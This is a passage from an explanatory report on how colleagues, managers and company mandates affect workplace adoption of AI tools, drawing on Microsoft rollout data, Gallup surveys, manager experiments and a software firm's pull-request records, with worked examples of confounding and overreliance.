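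Colleagues' use was less closely linked to whether engineers kept using the tool than to whether they first tried it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as having kept it if they used it on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with their first use. The odds of keeping it were 66% higher for engineers in the top band for colleagues' use under the same second-level manager, and 22% higher for those whose direct manager used the tool. If 40% of engineers with no exposure kept using it (another invented figure), the share would rise to about 53% and 45% respectively. For code-review peers, the rise in odds was similar to the one for first use.

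Exposure to one manager is hard to compare with exposure to a quarter of a large group, because the group includes more people. If a second-level manager has 40 engineers, a quarter of them is ten people. In that case, if the associations were all due to influence and each colleague counted equally, the direct manager's example would have as much influence as that of about five colleagues. The consulting experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues also compared unequal amounts of exposure.

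Engineers who had used the older Copilot on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the new tool than those who had never used it, but 12–15% lower odds of keeping it, perhaps because they had something familiar to go back to. Managers were about as likely to try the tool as mid-level engineers, though the estimates for managers are imprecise. So managers in this rollout do not seem to have been ahead of their staff, as they would need to be for a hierarchy to raise enthusiasm across a whole company.

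### When similar people do similar things

Engineers who work near one another tend to be alike. The tendency of similar people to be connected, called homophily, can look like influence between them.

Suppose one group of engineers maintains servers, where a command-line tool is useful, and each of them has a 14.3% chance of trying it in any week. Another group designs screens, and each of them has a 5% chance. After two weeks, about 27% of the server group and 10% of the design group have tried the tool. In the third week, the remaining server engineers have more colleagues who have used the tool than the remaining designers do, and their odds of trying it are 216% higher. That matches the largest association in the Microsoft data, even though colleagues had no influence on each other in this example. If both groups belonged to the same division and submitted similar amounts of code, the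 model's controls would not remove the association, because they do not include the kind of work engineers do.

The economist Charles Manski calls this kind of difficulty the reflection problem. In his lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics could watch any number of times and still not know whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

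Manski's earlier paper, *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), shows formally how two different explanations can fit the same data exactly. In a simple case, let m be the share of a group that uses a tool, w the share that would use it because of their work alone, and β the strength of colleagues' influence. Then m = w + βm, which gives m = w / (1 − β).

Suppose 40% of the server group and 20% of the design group now use the tool. If β is 0, their work explains all of this use. If β is 0.5, their work alone would have led to 20% and 10%, and imitation doubled both. Both cases produce the same usage figures, so a company cannot predict from those figures alone how much a training course would increase use. If the course raises w by 5 percentage points, use rises by 5 points in the first case and by 10 in the second.

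The Microsoft study avoids part of this problem by looking at what colleagues did before an engineer first used the tool. An engineer who has never used it cannot have influenced those colleagues by using it. But the order of events does not rule out similarity as the explanation, since the server engineers in the example also tried the tool one after another. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that researchers who only observe a network generally cannot separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions.

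### How much of apparent influence is similarity

*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) estimated how large the error can be. The study followed the spread of Yahoo! Go, a mobile application launched in July 2007, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger. Adoption looked contagious, because the share of adopters among a person's contacts was five times as high for adopters as for others. Friends were also two to six times as likely to adopt within two days of each other as they would have been if adoption dates were shuffled at random.

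Aral and colleagues then compared people who had an adopter friend with people who had none but were just as likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics. These included where people lived, what phones they had and which web pages they read. In the first two-week comparison, people with an adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matched counterparts. Across the whole period, similarity accounted for just over half of the adoptions among people with an adopter friend. Influence accounted for at most the rest, because friends may also have been alike in ways the 46 characteristics missed.

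Comparisons with random users exaggerated influence most in the early weeks, because the first adopters were unusually similar to one another, and among people with many adopter friends, where the exaggeration reached 700%. The Microsoft study may have the same weaknesses, since it covers the first months of a rollout and its largest figure comes from engineers with many colleagues who used the tool. But its figures are probably less inflated than the ninefold one from Yahoo, which was not adjusted for similarity. Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for several traits, including each engineer's past use of a closely related tool.

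### When a boss tells everyone to try it

Engineers under the same second-level manager also receive the same instructions. If that manager asks all 40 of them to try Copilot CLI by the end of the month, a few will do so at once and others later, when more of their colleagues already use it. In the records, the later engineers will appear to be copying their colleagues, even though they are all responding to the manager's request.

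Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study on 29 April because Microsoft announced shortly afterwards that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. Engineers switching under instruction would have looked like people adopting the tool by choice. Any smaller instructions during the study period would have had the same effect, but the study has no record of them. The strongest association was among engineers who shared a second-level manager, where an instruction from that manager would show up.

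Engineers whose direct manager used the tool had 82% higher odds of trying it, but only 22% higher odds of continuing to use it. These figures also fit fairly well with managers telling engineers to try the tool, since an engineer can open it once to comply and then ignore it. But there are other possible explanations. For example, an engineer who copies her manager out of curiosity, without being told to, may also lose interest within a fortnight.

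Murphy-Hill and colleagues concede that they cannot separate influence from homophily, and that the link with managers' use may reflect "implicit or explicit directives". They also disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, encourages their use and owns GitHub. They write that they were under no explicit pressure, but that their position may have shaped their questions, design and interpretation. Even so, they conclude that first use spread mainly through social networks, and they advise companies to make engineers' use of such tools visible to colleagues. The data support the weaker claim that having colleagues who use the tool is a good predictor of trying it.

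Their advice might also increase unchecked use, since agents in Biswas's simulation copied that as well as checking. Microsoft's records do not distinguish engineers who test the code the AI tool writes from those who accept it untested, so they cannot show which habit visible use would spread.

### An earlier experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot

Random assignment avoids the problem of homophily, because chance decides who receives a tool. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. Half of them received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to e-mail, video meetings and documents. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft. A later version of the paper reports that workers who used the tool spent two hours less on e-mail each week, with no detectable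 change in the amount or mix of their work.

To test whether colleagues mattered, the researchers split the workers in half by how many of their closest colleagues also had a licence. The tool had much the same effects in both halves. It cut the time taken to finish jointly written documents by about 54 hours among workers with more licensed colleagues and 18 hours among the others, but the 36-hour difference has a margin of error of roughly 60 hours either way, so it could easily be due to chance.

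The experiment had little power to detect an effect of colleagues because each firm could buy only 300 licences. The typical worker had one close colleague with a licence, and even in the half with more licences, an average of 37% of close colleagues had one. Workers in the experiment used Copilot in only about 41% of weeks. If their colleagues did the same, about 15% of close colleagues in the half with more licences used it in any given week, well below the highest band in the later study of engineers.

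Dillon and colleagues also looked at how often people used the tool, which is closer to what Murphy-Hill and colleagues measured. Within a firm, workers with more licensed colleagues used Copilot slightly more. Having the typical share of licensed colleagues, about 12%, rather than none was associated with using it in an extra 0.65% of weeks. This is much weaker than the pattern among Microsoft's engineers, but the two results are hard to compare because one concerns colleagues' access to the tool and the other their actual use. The number of licensed colleagues a worker had was not random, so the same doubts about similarity apply to this small link.

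A worker's firm mattered far more. Workers used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. The firm alone explained about 26% of the variation in use, while detailed measures of how each person had worked before the experiment explained about 12%. Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management may account for the differences between firms, but they had no data on either. If they are right, what senior managers do could affect use a good deal, even where immediate colleagues have no effect.

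### More merged code, of unknown quality

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also asked whether the coding agents increased output, this time including users of Claude Code as well as Copilot CLI. They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that become part of the shared code. From early January to late April, active engineers who had taken up either tool in the first week merged about 24% more pull requests than the researchers' model predicted they would have without it (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

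The conflict of interest is most awkward in the comparison between the two tools. Engineers merged 24.9% more changes in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own product, than in weeks when they used no agent. For Claude Code, the difference was 11.4%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI better suited the way Microsoft works.

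A count of merged changes includes the faulty ones. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month, 5 of them faulty, and now merges 124, 29 of them faulty. It merges 24% more changes but still produces 95 sound ones. If only 6 of the 124 were faulty, it would produce 118 sound ones. Murphy-Hill and colleagues accept that their measure may miss problems such as more complicated code, and they call quality the "pressing open question".

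Counting the faults would reveal some overreliance if the records showed which faulty code came from the agent. Underreliance would be harder to find, because good code that an engineer rejects never reaches a pull request.

One of the 609 people who answered a survey after an internal training event thought AI coding agents suited senior developers, who can check the results for "correctness, completeness, and sanity", but doubted that juniors could use them as effectively. Junior engineers were less likely to try Copilot CLI, with odds 13–14% below those of mid-level engineers. That may be sensible caution or a missed opportunity, depending on how well they would have checked the code. The survey cannot show which, and people who chose to attend an event about AI agents are probably keener on them than most.

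### A trial with helpers in bank branches

A trial at a commercial bank in Uganda is designed to measure the quality of people's decisions as well as their use of an AI tool. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro, 2026), loan officers in 40 branches will receive standard training and a tool that helps them assess credit applications. The researchers have paired similar branches. One branch in each pair, chosen at random, also gets a facilitator, an employee who encourages colleagues to use the tool, solves problems and passes on what others have learned about it. The bank is to choose facilitators who are both helpful and comfortable with technology.

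This design addresses both rival explanations for the Microsoft results, because the paired branches start out alike and head office can send both the same instructions. If officers in branches with facilitators use the tool more or make better decisions, the facilitators are the likely reason. But with only 20 branches on each side, the trial could miss a modest effect. The researchers hope to add the bank's other 40 branches later.

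*Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* (Castro, 2026) describes a companion study at the same bank. The study compares branches that have the AI tool with branches that don't, and will examine whether officers who have it still turn to colleagues and supervisors for help. If they consult one another less, they may have fewer chances to hear about the tool's mistakes.

The intervention was due to run from September 2026 to the end of 2027, and the researchers have posted no results. Because the facilitators are peers, the trial will not show what happens when a branch manager praises the tool. It also combines encouragement with information from other branches, and the two could have opposite effects. If the tool recommends a loan to a farmer who cannot repay it, a facilitator's encouragement to use the tool may make an officer more likely to approve the loan. But the officer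 may check the farmer's accounts first if the facilitator passes on a warning from another branch that the tool misjudges seasonal incomes.

The registration lists the quality of credit decisions as an outcome without defining it. Separating overreliance from underreliance will be difficult, because a bank learns whether borrowers repay only if it lends to them. If an officer rejects a sound application that the tool recommended, the bank may never find out.

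## What Gallup's surveys show about managers and AI use

Microsoft's records cover one company and one kind of work. Gallup, a polling firm that also advises companies on managing people, has surveyed a national panel of American employees about AI since 2023. In *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, Makridis (2026) used answers from more than 30,000 of these employees, up to early 2026, to study how managers affect AI use. Many answered several times, so he could follow individuals over time.

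Employees in these surveys describe themselves, their managers and their employers. The surveys did not include AI answers for them to accept or reject, so the results cover adoption and opinion rather than reliance on AI answers.

### Leaders use AI more than their staff

Makridis counts people as frequent users if they use AI in their job at least a few times a week. Their share of the workforce rose from 9.7% in 2023 to 27.4% in early 2026. At the end of 2025 it was in the low 40s among senior leaders, about 30% among supervisors and in the low 20s among individual contributors, who answer only for their own work. Later figures, from Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, show the gap widening:

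| Frequent AI users | 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 51% |
| Managers | 15% | 36% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 26% |

In August 2026, 32% of all employees were frequent users, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks AI use.

Gallup also found that 21% of leaders called AI's effect on their productivity extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. In the averaging model, a hierarchy raises overall trust in AI only when leaders trust it more than their staff do. Microsoft's managers did not seem to, but leaders across the country do seem to, although being pleased with a tool is not quite the same as trusting it.

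Since 2024, most of the growth in AI use has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones. Makridis found that from one survey to the next, 28% of occasional users became frequent users and 17.5% stopped using it, while three quarters of non-users remained non-users. Managers may therefore now have less influence on whether employees try AI than on how much of their work employees do with it.

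### Employees who see a clear plan

Gallup asked employees whether their organisation had communicated a clear plan or strategy for bringing AI into its work. Those who said yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users, after Makridis allowed for age, education, other personal details and six opinions about the workplace. None of those opinions came close. Employees whose trust in their organisation's leaders was one standard deviation higher, for example, were only 1.6 points more likely to use AI frequently. (This is trust in people, not in the tool.)

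The 27 points probably overstate the effect of having a plan for AI, because the calculation does not adjust for industry or occupation. About 60% of people in technology use AI frequently, compared with 15% in hospitality, travel and food. A software firm is likely to have both a plan for AI and plenty of work suited to AI.

Frequent users may also be more likely to notice that their employer has a plan for AI. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that 26% of individual contributors told Gallup they did not know whether their employer had adopted AI, compared with 16% of managers and 7% of leaders. This suggests that people in the same company can give different answers about whether it has adopted AI.

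Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were more likely to say there was a clear plan, and this link was stronger than the links with the other five opinions. Makridis concludes that people judge their company's AI strategy by how their managers talk to them day to day rather than by formal announcements. But contented employees may simply answer both questions more favourably.

### Clear instructions and safe mistakes

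Makridis offers a model of why managers might matter. Each worker chooses *a*, the share of her tasks she does with AI, by weighing the benefit against the trouble and risk of experimenting. Three things set by the firm and its managers affect the choice: *E*, the investment in training and in fitting AI into the work; *S*, how clearly managers explain how to use it; and θ, psychological safety, which here means how free workers feel to make early mistakes without harming their careers. In the simplest version,

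a = θ × (α + βE + γSE), up to a maximum of 1.

The benefit of AI without any investment is α. Investment alone adds βE, and clear explanation increases the value of that investment by γSE. For illustration, suppose E is 1, α is 0.1, and β and γ are both 0.2.

| Share of tasks done with AI | Little safety (θ = 0.5) | More safety (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear explanation (S = 0) | 15% | 30% |
| Clear explanation (S = 1) | 25% | 50% |

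Clear explanation adds 10 points where workers feel unsafe and 20 where they feel safe, so explanation and a sense of safety each increase the other's effect. Makridis expects the benefits of AI use, such as higher engagement, to follow the same pattern.

The model explains how much people use AI, not how well they judge it. Managers could also affect whether staff check AI's answers, by the same two routes. In an extension of the model, clear communication brings workers closer to the practices the firm wants, including its quality standards. A manager could use it to explain which answers need checking. Staff who feel safe might also be more willing to admit that the assistant had misled them, which would warn their colleagues. Gallup's data don't cover either possibility.

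### Comparing people with themselves

Makridis next asked whether frequent AI use goes with better or worse working lives, and whether a clear plan makes a difference. He measured engagement, roughly enthusiasm for one's job, with four questions, such as whether employees know what their employer expects of them. Gallup measured burnout by asking employees how often they feel burned out.

Comparing different people is risky, because ambitious or cheerful employees may use AI more, notice the company's plan and enjoy their work without any of these causing the others. The within-person design compares each employee's answers over time, so a constant trait such as cheerfulness does not affect the result. The design also removes the effect of changes that affected everyone between surveys. It cannot separate changes that occur together in one person's life, such as when a promotion brings more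 AI use, a better view of the company's plans and more enthusiasm in the same quarter. Greater enthusiasm may also come first and lead people to try new tools.

The job-switcher design covers only people who changed employer, using their answers in the surveys just before and after the move. Gallup does not record employers, so Makridis inferred a move when someone's stated length of service fell by more than a year. Because these people entered a different organisation, a change in their answers is less likely to be only a change of mood about the same one. But a new job also brings new pay, tasks and colleagues, and people choose where to go.

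The table gives the difference in engagement and burnout between frequent AI use and little or none, in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Engagement, no clear plan | Engagement, clear plan | Burnout, no clear plan | Burnout, clear plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | −0.01 | +0.20 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Same people over time | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| People who changed employer | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.27 | +0.04 |

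The link between having a clear plan and engagement shrinks by 70%, from 0.213 to 0.064, when Makridis compares the same people over time, so most of the original link came from lasting differences between people. The remaining link is small, equivalent to moving an employee from the 50th percentile of engagement to about the 53rd. It is probably not due to chance, and it holds up when he allows for trends within each occupation.

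The results for burnout are weaker. When the same people are compared over time, the difference a clear plan makes is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference looks much larger among people who changed employer, for whom the extra burnout associated with frequent AI use is 0.27 without a clear plan and 0.04 with one. However, that estimate rests on about 3,500 observations, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 0.53 to an increase of 0.06. Makridis writes that a clear strategy "tends to flip both signs", meaning that frequent use becomes associated with higher engagement and lower burnout. But in the comparison of different people, frequent use is still associated with higher burnout when there is a clear plan, though the association is smaller.

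### Productivity people expect

Frequent users who trusted their leaders more also expected larger productivity gains from AI. In the within-person results, each extra standard deviation of trust was associated with a further 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations of perceived gain for frequent users. These large estimates come from the smallest samples in the paper, of 344 and 266 observations. When all 2,856 observations were used to compare different people, the estimate was 0.04 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Makridis thinks differences between people hid the true relationship in the larger sample. The large estimates may also be due to chance.

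Gallup asked employees what effect they thought AI tools would have on their productivity, so the answers are forecasts. Even honest reports of past gains would not show how accurate their work was, because someone who stops checking AI answers saves time and feels more productive whether or not errors increase. Worker A, who accepted 18 of the assistant's 20 wrong answers, might well have reported a bigger gain than Worker B.

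How employees used AI also varied with their trust in leaders. Among AI users, 37% of those with high trust used it to learn new things, compared with 28% of those with low trust, while about 37% of both groups used it to automate basic tasks. Makridis takes this as a sign that people experiment more when they feel safe. Using AI to learn may also be risky, because people new to a subject are less able to notice its mistakes.

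Makridis holds university posts and also works for Gallup, which sells advice on management and employee engagement and so benefits if companies believe that good managers make AI pay off. He states that his views are his own. He reports the weak results alongside the strong ones, and is more careful than Gallup is in its articles for managers.

### Taking apart 33% against 4%

In May 2026, 36% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that their manager actively supported their team's use of it. The figure was 28% when Kemp wrote *Manager Support Drives Employee AI Adoption* for Gallup. Gallup reports that 78% of those who strongly agreed were frequent users, compared with 44% of the rest.

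Another Gallup article, Meinen and Mulherin's *AI's Effect on Workplace Culture*, compares employees who strongly agreed that their manager championed AI with those who did not. In the first group, 33% also strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organisation, compared with 4% in the second. The trade press repeated the figures, for example in Wilson's (2026) *Half of CHROs not confident managers can guide AI use by workers*.

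The ratio of 33% to 4% is about eight, which is large mainly because 4% is small. The gap is 29 points. For frequent use, the gap is larger, at 34 points, but the ratio is only 1.8. Ratios on a small base are also unstable. Before rounding, the 4% could be anything from 3.5% to 4.5%, which alone moves the ratio between about 7 and 9.5. Gallup gives the ratio as 8.7 on one page and 9.3 on another.

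Two thirds of employees whose managers clearly support AI do not strongly agree that it has transformed work. Out of 100 employees in organisations with AI, about 36 have such a manager, and 12 of those 36 strongly agree, compared with about 3 of the other 64.

A more serious problem is that the same person answers both questions. Some people like AI, like their workplace and readily choose "strongly agree". Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees are such enthusiasts, and that 90% of them strongly agree that their manager supports AI and 43% that AI has transformed work. For the other 700, the figures are 13% and 2%. Suppose also that, within each group, a manager's support has no connection with whether work has changed.

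| | Enthusiasts | Others | All employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree that the manager supports AI | 270 | 91 | 361 |
| Of these, strongly agree that AI has transformed work | 116 | 2 | 118 (33%) |
| Do not strongly agree that the manager supports AI | 30 | 609 | 639 |
| Of these, strongly agree that AI has transformed work | 13 | 12 | 25 (4%) |

The result is 33% against 4%, even though managers had no effect. Real employees probably don't divide so neatly, and a supportive manager may well help. But we cannot tell from the headline figures whether managers help or some employees simply tend to give enthusiastic answers. A within-person comparison would remove the effect of that tendency, as it removed most of the link between clear plans and engagement. Makridis used it for clear plans and trust in leaders, but not for managers' support for AI.

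The comparison group, people who "do not strongly agree", also combines those who merely agree, those whose manager never mentions AI, and those whose manager distrusts staff who use it. Indifferent and hostile managers may have quite different effects.

Managers may also promote AI where it already works. Kemp reports that 44% of employees who do not use AI say the main reason is that they do not think it can help with their job. If they are right, they are not using AI too little, and their managers have little reason to promote it. Managers and staff who do similar work will also tend to take up similar tools even if neither influences the other. This problem, known as homophily, also makes the Microsoft data harder to interpret. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, adds that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already.

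Gallup makes similar claims about engagement. In Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates*, 48% of employees whose managers supported AI were engaged at work, compared with 30% of those whose managers did not. National trends cannot show whether managers' support caused this gap. Support rose by four points between the first and second quarters of 2026, which would have raised engagement in these organisations by only 0.7 points even if support caused the whole 18-point gap. Harter (2026) reports in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* that overall engagement stayed at 31% in the first half of the year and then dropped.

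Gallup calls managers the strongest "driver" of AI adoption. In a report quoted by HR Dive, it says instead that, apart from technical integration, a manager who champions AI is the strongest predictor of whether employees use it. This claim is more cautious, because a manager's support could predict employees' use of AI without causing it.

### What changes a manager's mind

If managers do influence their staff, it matters what shapes the managers' own opinions of AI. Merritt and colleagues studied this in a November 2025 experiment with about 2,000 American and British managers. Each manager watched one of three videos, chosen at random and about two minutes long. One summarised research on how AI raises productivity, another covered evidence that it may displace workers, and the third, for comparison, gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then said how likely they were to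 adopt or expand AI in their team, and whether they would advocate for more or less of it in their organisation.

The video about job losses lowered managers' intention to adopt AI by 0.40 standard deviations and their willingness to advocate it by 0.44. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the comparison group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. They also planned to employ fewer people, by about 0.2 standard deviations, but because they intended to adopt less AI, they were not planning to replace their staff with it.

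The video about productivity had no average effect on any of these outcomes, and Merritt and colleagues can rule out average effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the managers already thought well of AI, so the video gave them little new information. But managers whose teams seldom used AI became more willing to advocate it, by around 0.2 standard deviations.

Managers who watched the video about AI displacing workers rated AI's benefits lower and its risks higher, and these two changes account for about 70% of the fall in their intention to adopt it. If anything, news of displacement suggests that AI can do the work, not that it makes mistakes. A manager may have good reasons to oppose a tool that threatens her team, but if her staff hear only that she has become less keen on the assistant, they may mistake this for a judgment on its answers.

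In the cascade example, the leader's test was right 80% of the time and each worker's 70%. If news about jobs, rather than her test, decides a quarter of the leader's verdicts, and those verdicts are right only half the time, her overall accuracy falls to 72.5%, barely better than a worker's. If news decides half of her verdicts, her accuracy falls to 65%, and a worker whose own test contradicts her should ignore her. But the workers cannot see which verdicts came from the test. Managers also tend to hear the same news, so ten department heads who turn against AI in the same week may all be reacting to one report.

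Fear for jobs may affect employees differently. Makridis found that people who thought AI was likely to eliminate their own job within five years were 9 to 15 points more likely to use it frequently. Perhaps they work in jobs that AI suits, or want to keep up. In *AI is fueling job fears. Strong managers can ease them*, Dunham (2026) also reports that frequent users worry more, and that employees with supportive managers worry less. If a manager stops promoting AI because of bad news about jobs, staff may therefore keep using it with less guidance.

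Managers may also take their views from their own bosses. In Merritt and colleagues' comparison group, those who reported strong support for AI from senior executives were much keener to adopt and promote it, as were those whose teams already used it a lot. Age, education and politics mattered far less. These are correlations, and executives may be most supportive where AI works best. But if managers do defer to executives, an employee who hears the same praise from a supervisor, a department head and a director may be getting only one independent opinion.

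The experiment measured intentions shortly after participants watched a video. The participants were people who take online surveys, and they are probably more at ease with technology than most managers. The experiment did not track them at work, so it does not show how long the effect lasted or whether their staff noticed any change.

### Whether managers can guide their staff

Meinen and Mulherin report a survey of 102 personnel chiefs, all members of a Gallup discussion group. Nearly all (99%) called AI important to their organisation's strategy, but half were not very confident, or not at all confident, that their managers could guide employees in using it. The group is small and unlikely to be typical, and the survey measured the chiefs' confidence rather than how well managers judge AI. Still, the 16% of managers who could not tell Gallup whether their employer had adopted AI would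 struggle to advise anyone on where AI makes mistakes.

The companies are responding with training for managers (57%), internal AI champions or centres of excellence (62%) and encouragement for employees to learn from one another (78%). Whether this helps staff rely on AI appropriately depends on what the managers and champions learn to tell them. Gallup advises leaders to specify where employees should not use AI and where human judgment remains essential, and such guidance could help staff catch errors. In its survey question, however, Gallup asks only whether a manager actively supports the team's use of AI. A manager who tells her staff not to use AI for contracts, because she has seen it misread them, may get a lower score than one who praises it for everything.

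## Companies that order their staff to use AI

Gallup found that employees whose managers support AI tend to use it more, but some companies require their staff to use it. In April 2025, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Staff who wanted to hire someone first had to show that AI could not do the job. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, went further that year and dismissed engineers who did not take up AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both companies as examples of a mandate, a term it uses for anything from a stated expectation to enforced adoption.

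### Obeying without believing

An order to use AI can raise use without changing anyone's opinion of the tool. A worker may open it only to comply and then ignore its output. She may accept answers she doubts because she expects her boss to reward her for doing so, as in Almog's model. Or she may use the tool in earnest and come to think better or worse of it. The company's usage figures rise in all three cases.

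An order to use AI also makes it harder for staff to learn from colleagues. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of suiting the work, and each worker's own test of it is right 70% of the time. If people choose freely and go by their own tests, seeing one colleague use the tool raises the chance that it suits the work to 70%. If the company orders everyone to use it, and four in five comply regardless of their test results while the rest still go by their tests, 94% of staff will use a suitable tool and 86% will use an unsuitable one. Seeing a colleague use it then raises the chance that it suits the work to only about 52%.

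A newcomer who sees five users and does not know about the order would put the odds at about 69 to 1, when they are really about 1.6 to 1. A colleague's refusal to use the tool is still as informative as before, because in this example only people whose own tests went badly refuse.

### Ranking staff by how much they use

Meta told its employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January 2026 it changed its performance reviews to offer the best performers bonuses of 200% or more. One employee then built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by the number of tokens they used (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI model processes, each about four characters long. The dashboard listed the top 250 users and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

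Over 30 days, Meta's roughly 85,000 employees used more than 60 trillion tokens. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The ranking closed two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. The company also has an official token dashboard for software engineers.

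A ranking of this kind puts numbers on a descriptive norm, but they measure only how much AI each employee uses. An employee who leaves an agent running overnight may never read what it produces, so his total doesn't show how much he relies on it. Some executives also tie their approval to quantity. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

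Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews. Several employees still worried that managers were watching the counts, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools, Fortune (2026) reported, citing interviews in the Financial Times. The freelancers in Almog's study were also unconvinced that their evaluator would consider only accuracy.

### A company that set out to double its output

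He and colleagues had access to the internal records of a company that had given such an order. The unnamed company is a mid-sized software firm with several hundred people in research and development. In June 2025 its chief technology officer e-mailed these staff the goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests, or accepted code changes, per engineer per month. It paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit how much anyone used them.

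The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Most of the analysis uses the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
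| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output barely changed when the company issued the order. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, adjusting for the trend among colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Output doubled overall, but the rest of the increase came in early 2026, reached all developers at once, and could be due to AI or to something else. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains, one of which could have been due to chance.

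The order reached everyone on the same day, so there is no comparison group. It does seem to have led to widespread adoption, since most developers started using the company's main AI tool afterwards. But heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. If the difference is due to the tool, people who open it just to satisfy an order will produce little more than before. The difference may also arise because productive developers find more to do with AI.

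A public target gives developers a reason to inflate their number of pull requests, for example by splitting work into smaller pieces. He et al. checked for this and found that the typical pull request grew, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Gaming the target is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase, though these checks do not measure how useful the added code was.

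### Fewer people reading the code

By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. Reviewers may have read those changes carefully. The company kept up mostly by letting code bypass human reviewers, and late in the period it let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

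Reviewers may check less even if their trust in AI hasn't grown. In the simplified version of Biswas's model, workers stop checking once their trust passes 0.8. If a doubled workload also doubles the burden of checking, that cutoff falls to 0.6, so a reviewer whose trust is 0.7 stops checking.

Reversions, which are pull requests that cancel an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even though people were reading much less of the code. Careless reliance on AI should have let more faulty code through and raised that share. In the week after an AI-written change, its author opened more bug fixes than after other changes, but also more new features, by almost the same amount. These results are fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI's code may have been good enough to deserve the extra reliance, or the automated reviewers may have caught the faults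 that people used to catch.

But developers reverse a change only if someone notices that it is faulty. The reversion rate is therefore the share of changes with a serious fault multiplied by the chance that someone finds the fault and reverses the change. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and developers reversed half of them. If 8% are now faulty and developers reverse a quarter, the rate is 2% both times, although three times as many faulty changes survive. The share of faulty changes that developers reverse could fall like this if fewer people read the code.

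Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They also had no records of service failures or of how hard the code had become to maintain, and such problems may take longer to appear than the study lasted.

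Reversions don't measure underreliance either. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%. The rejected ones may have been faulty, or reviewers may have rejected sound code.

The firm was unusually well placed to order its staff to use AI, with unlimited tools and many new projects. Gains in its older code were small and uncertain. He and colleagues also cite research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which managers who demand more without giving people time to learn the tools undermine the gains they want.

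### What is known about the Amazon outages

In early 2026, news reports linked outages at Amazon to AI coding tools. Amazon disputes much of this, and only part of it is settled.

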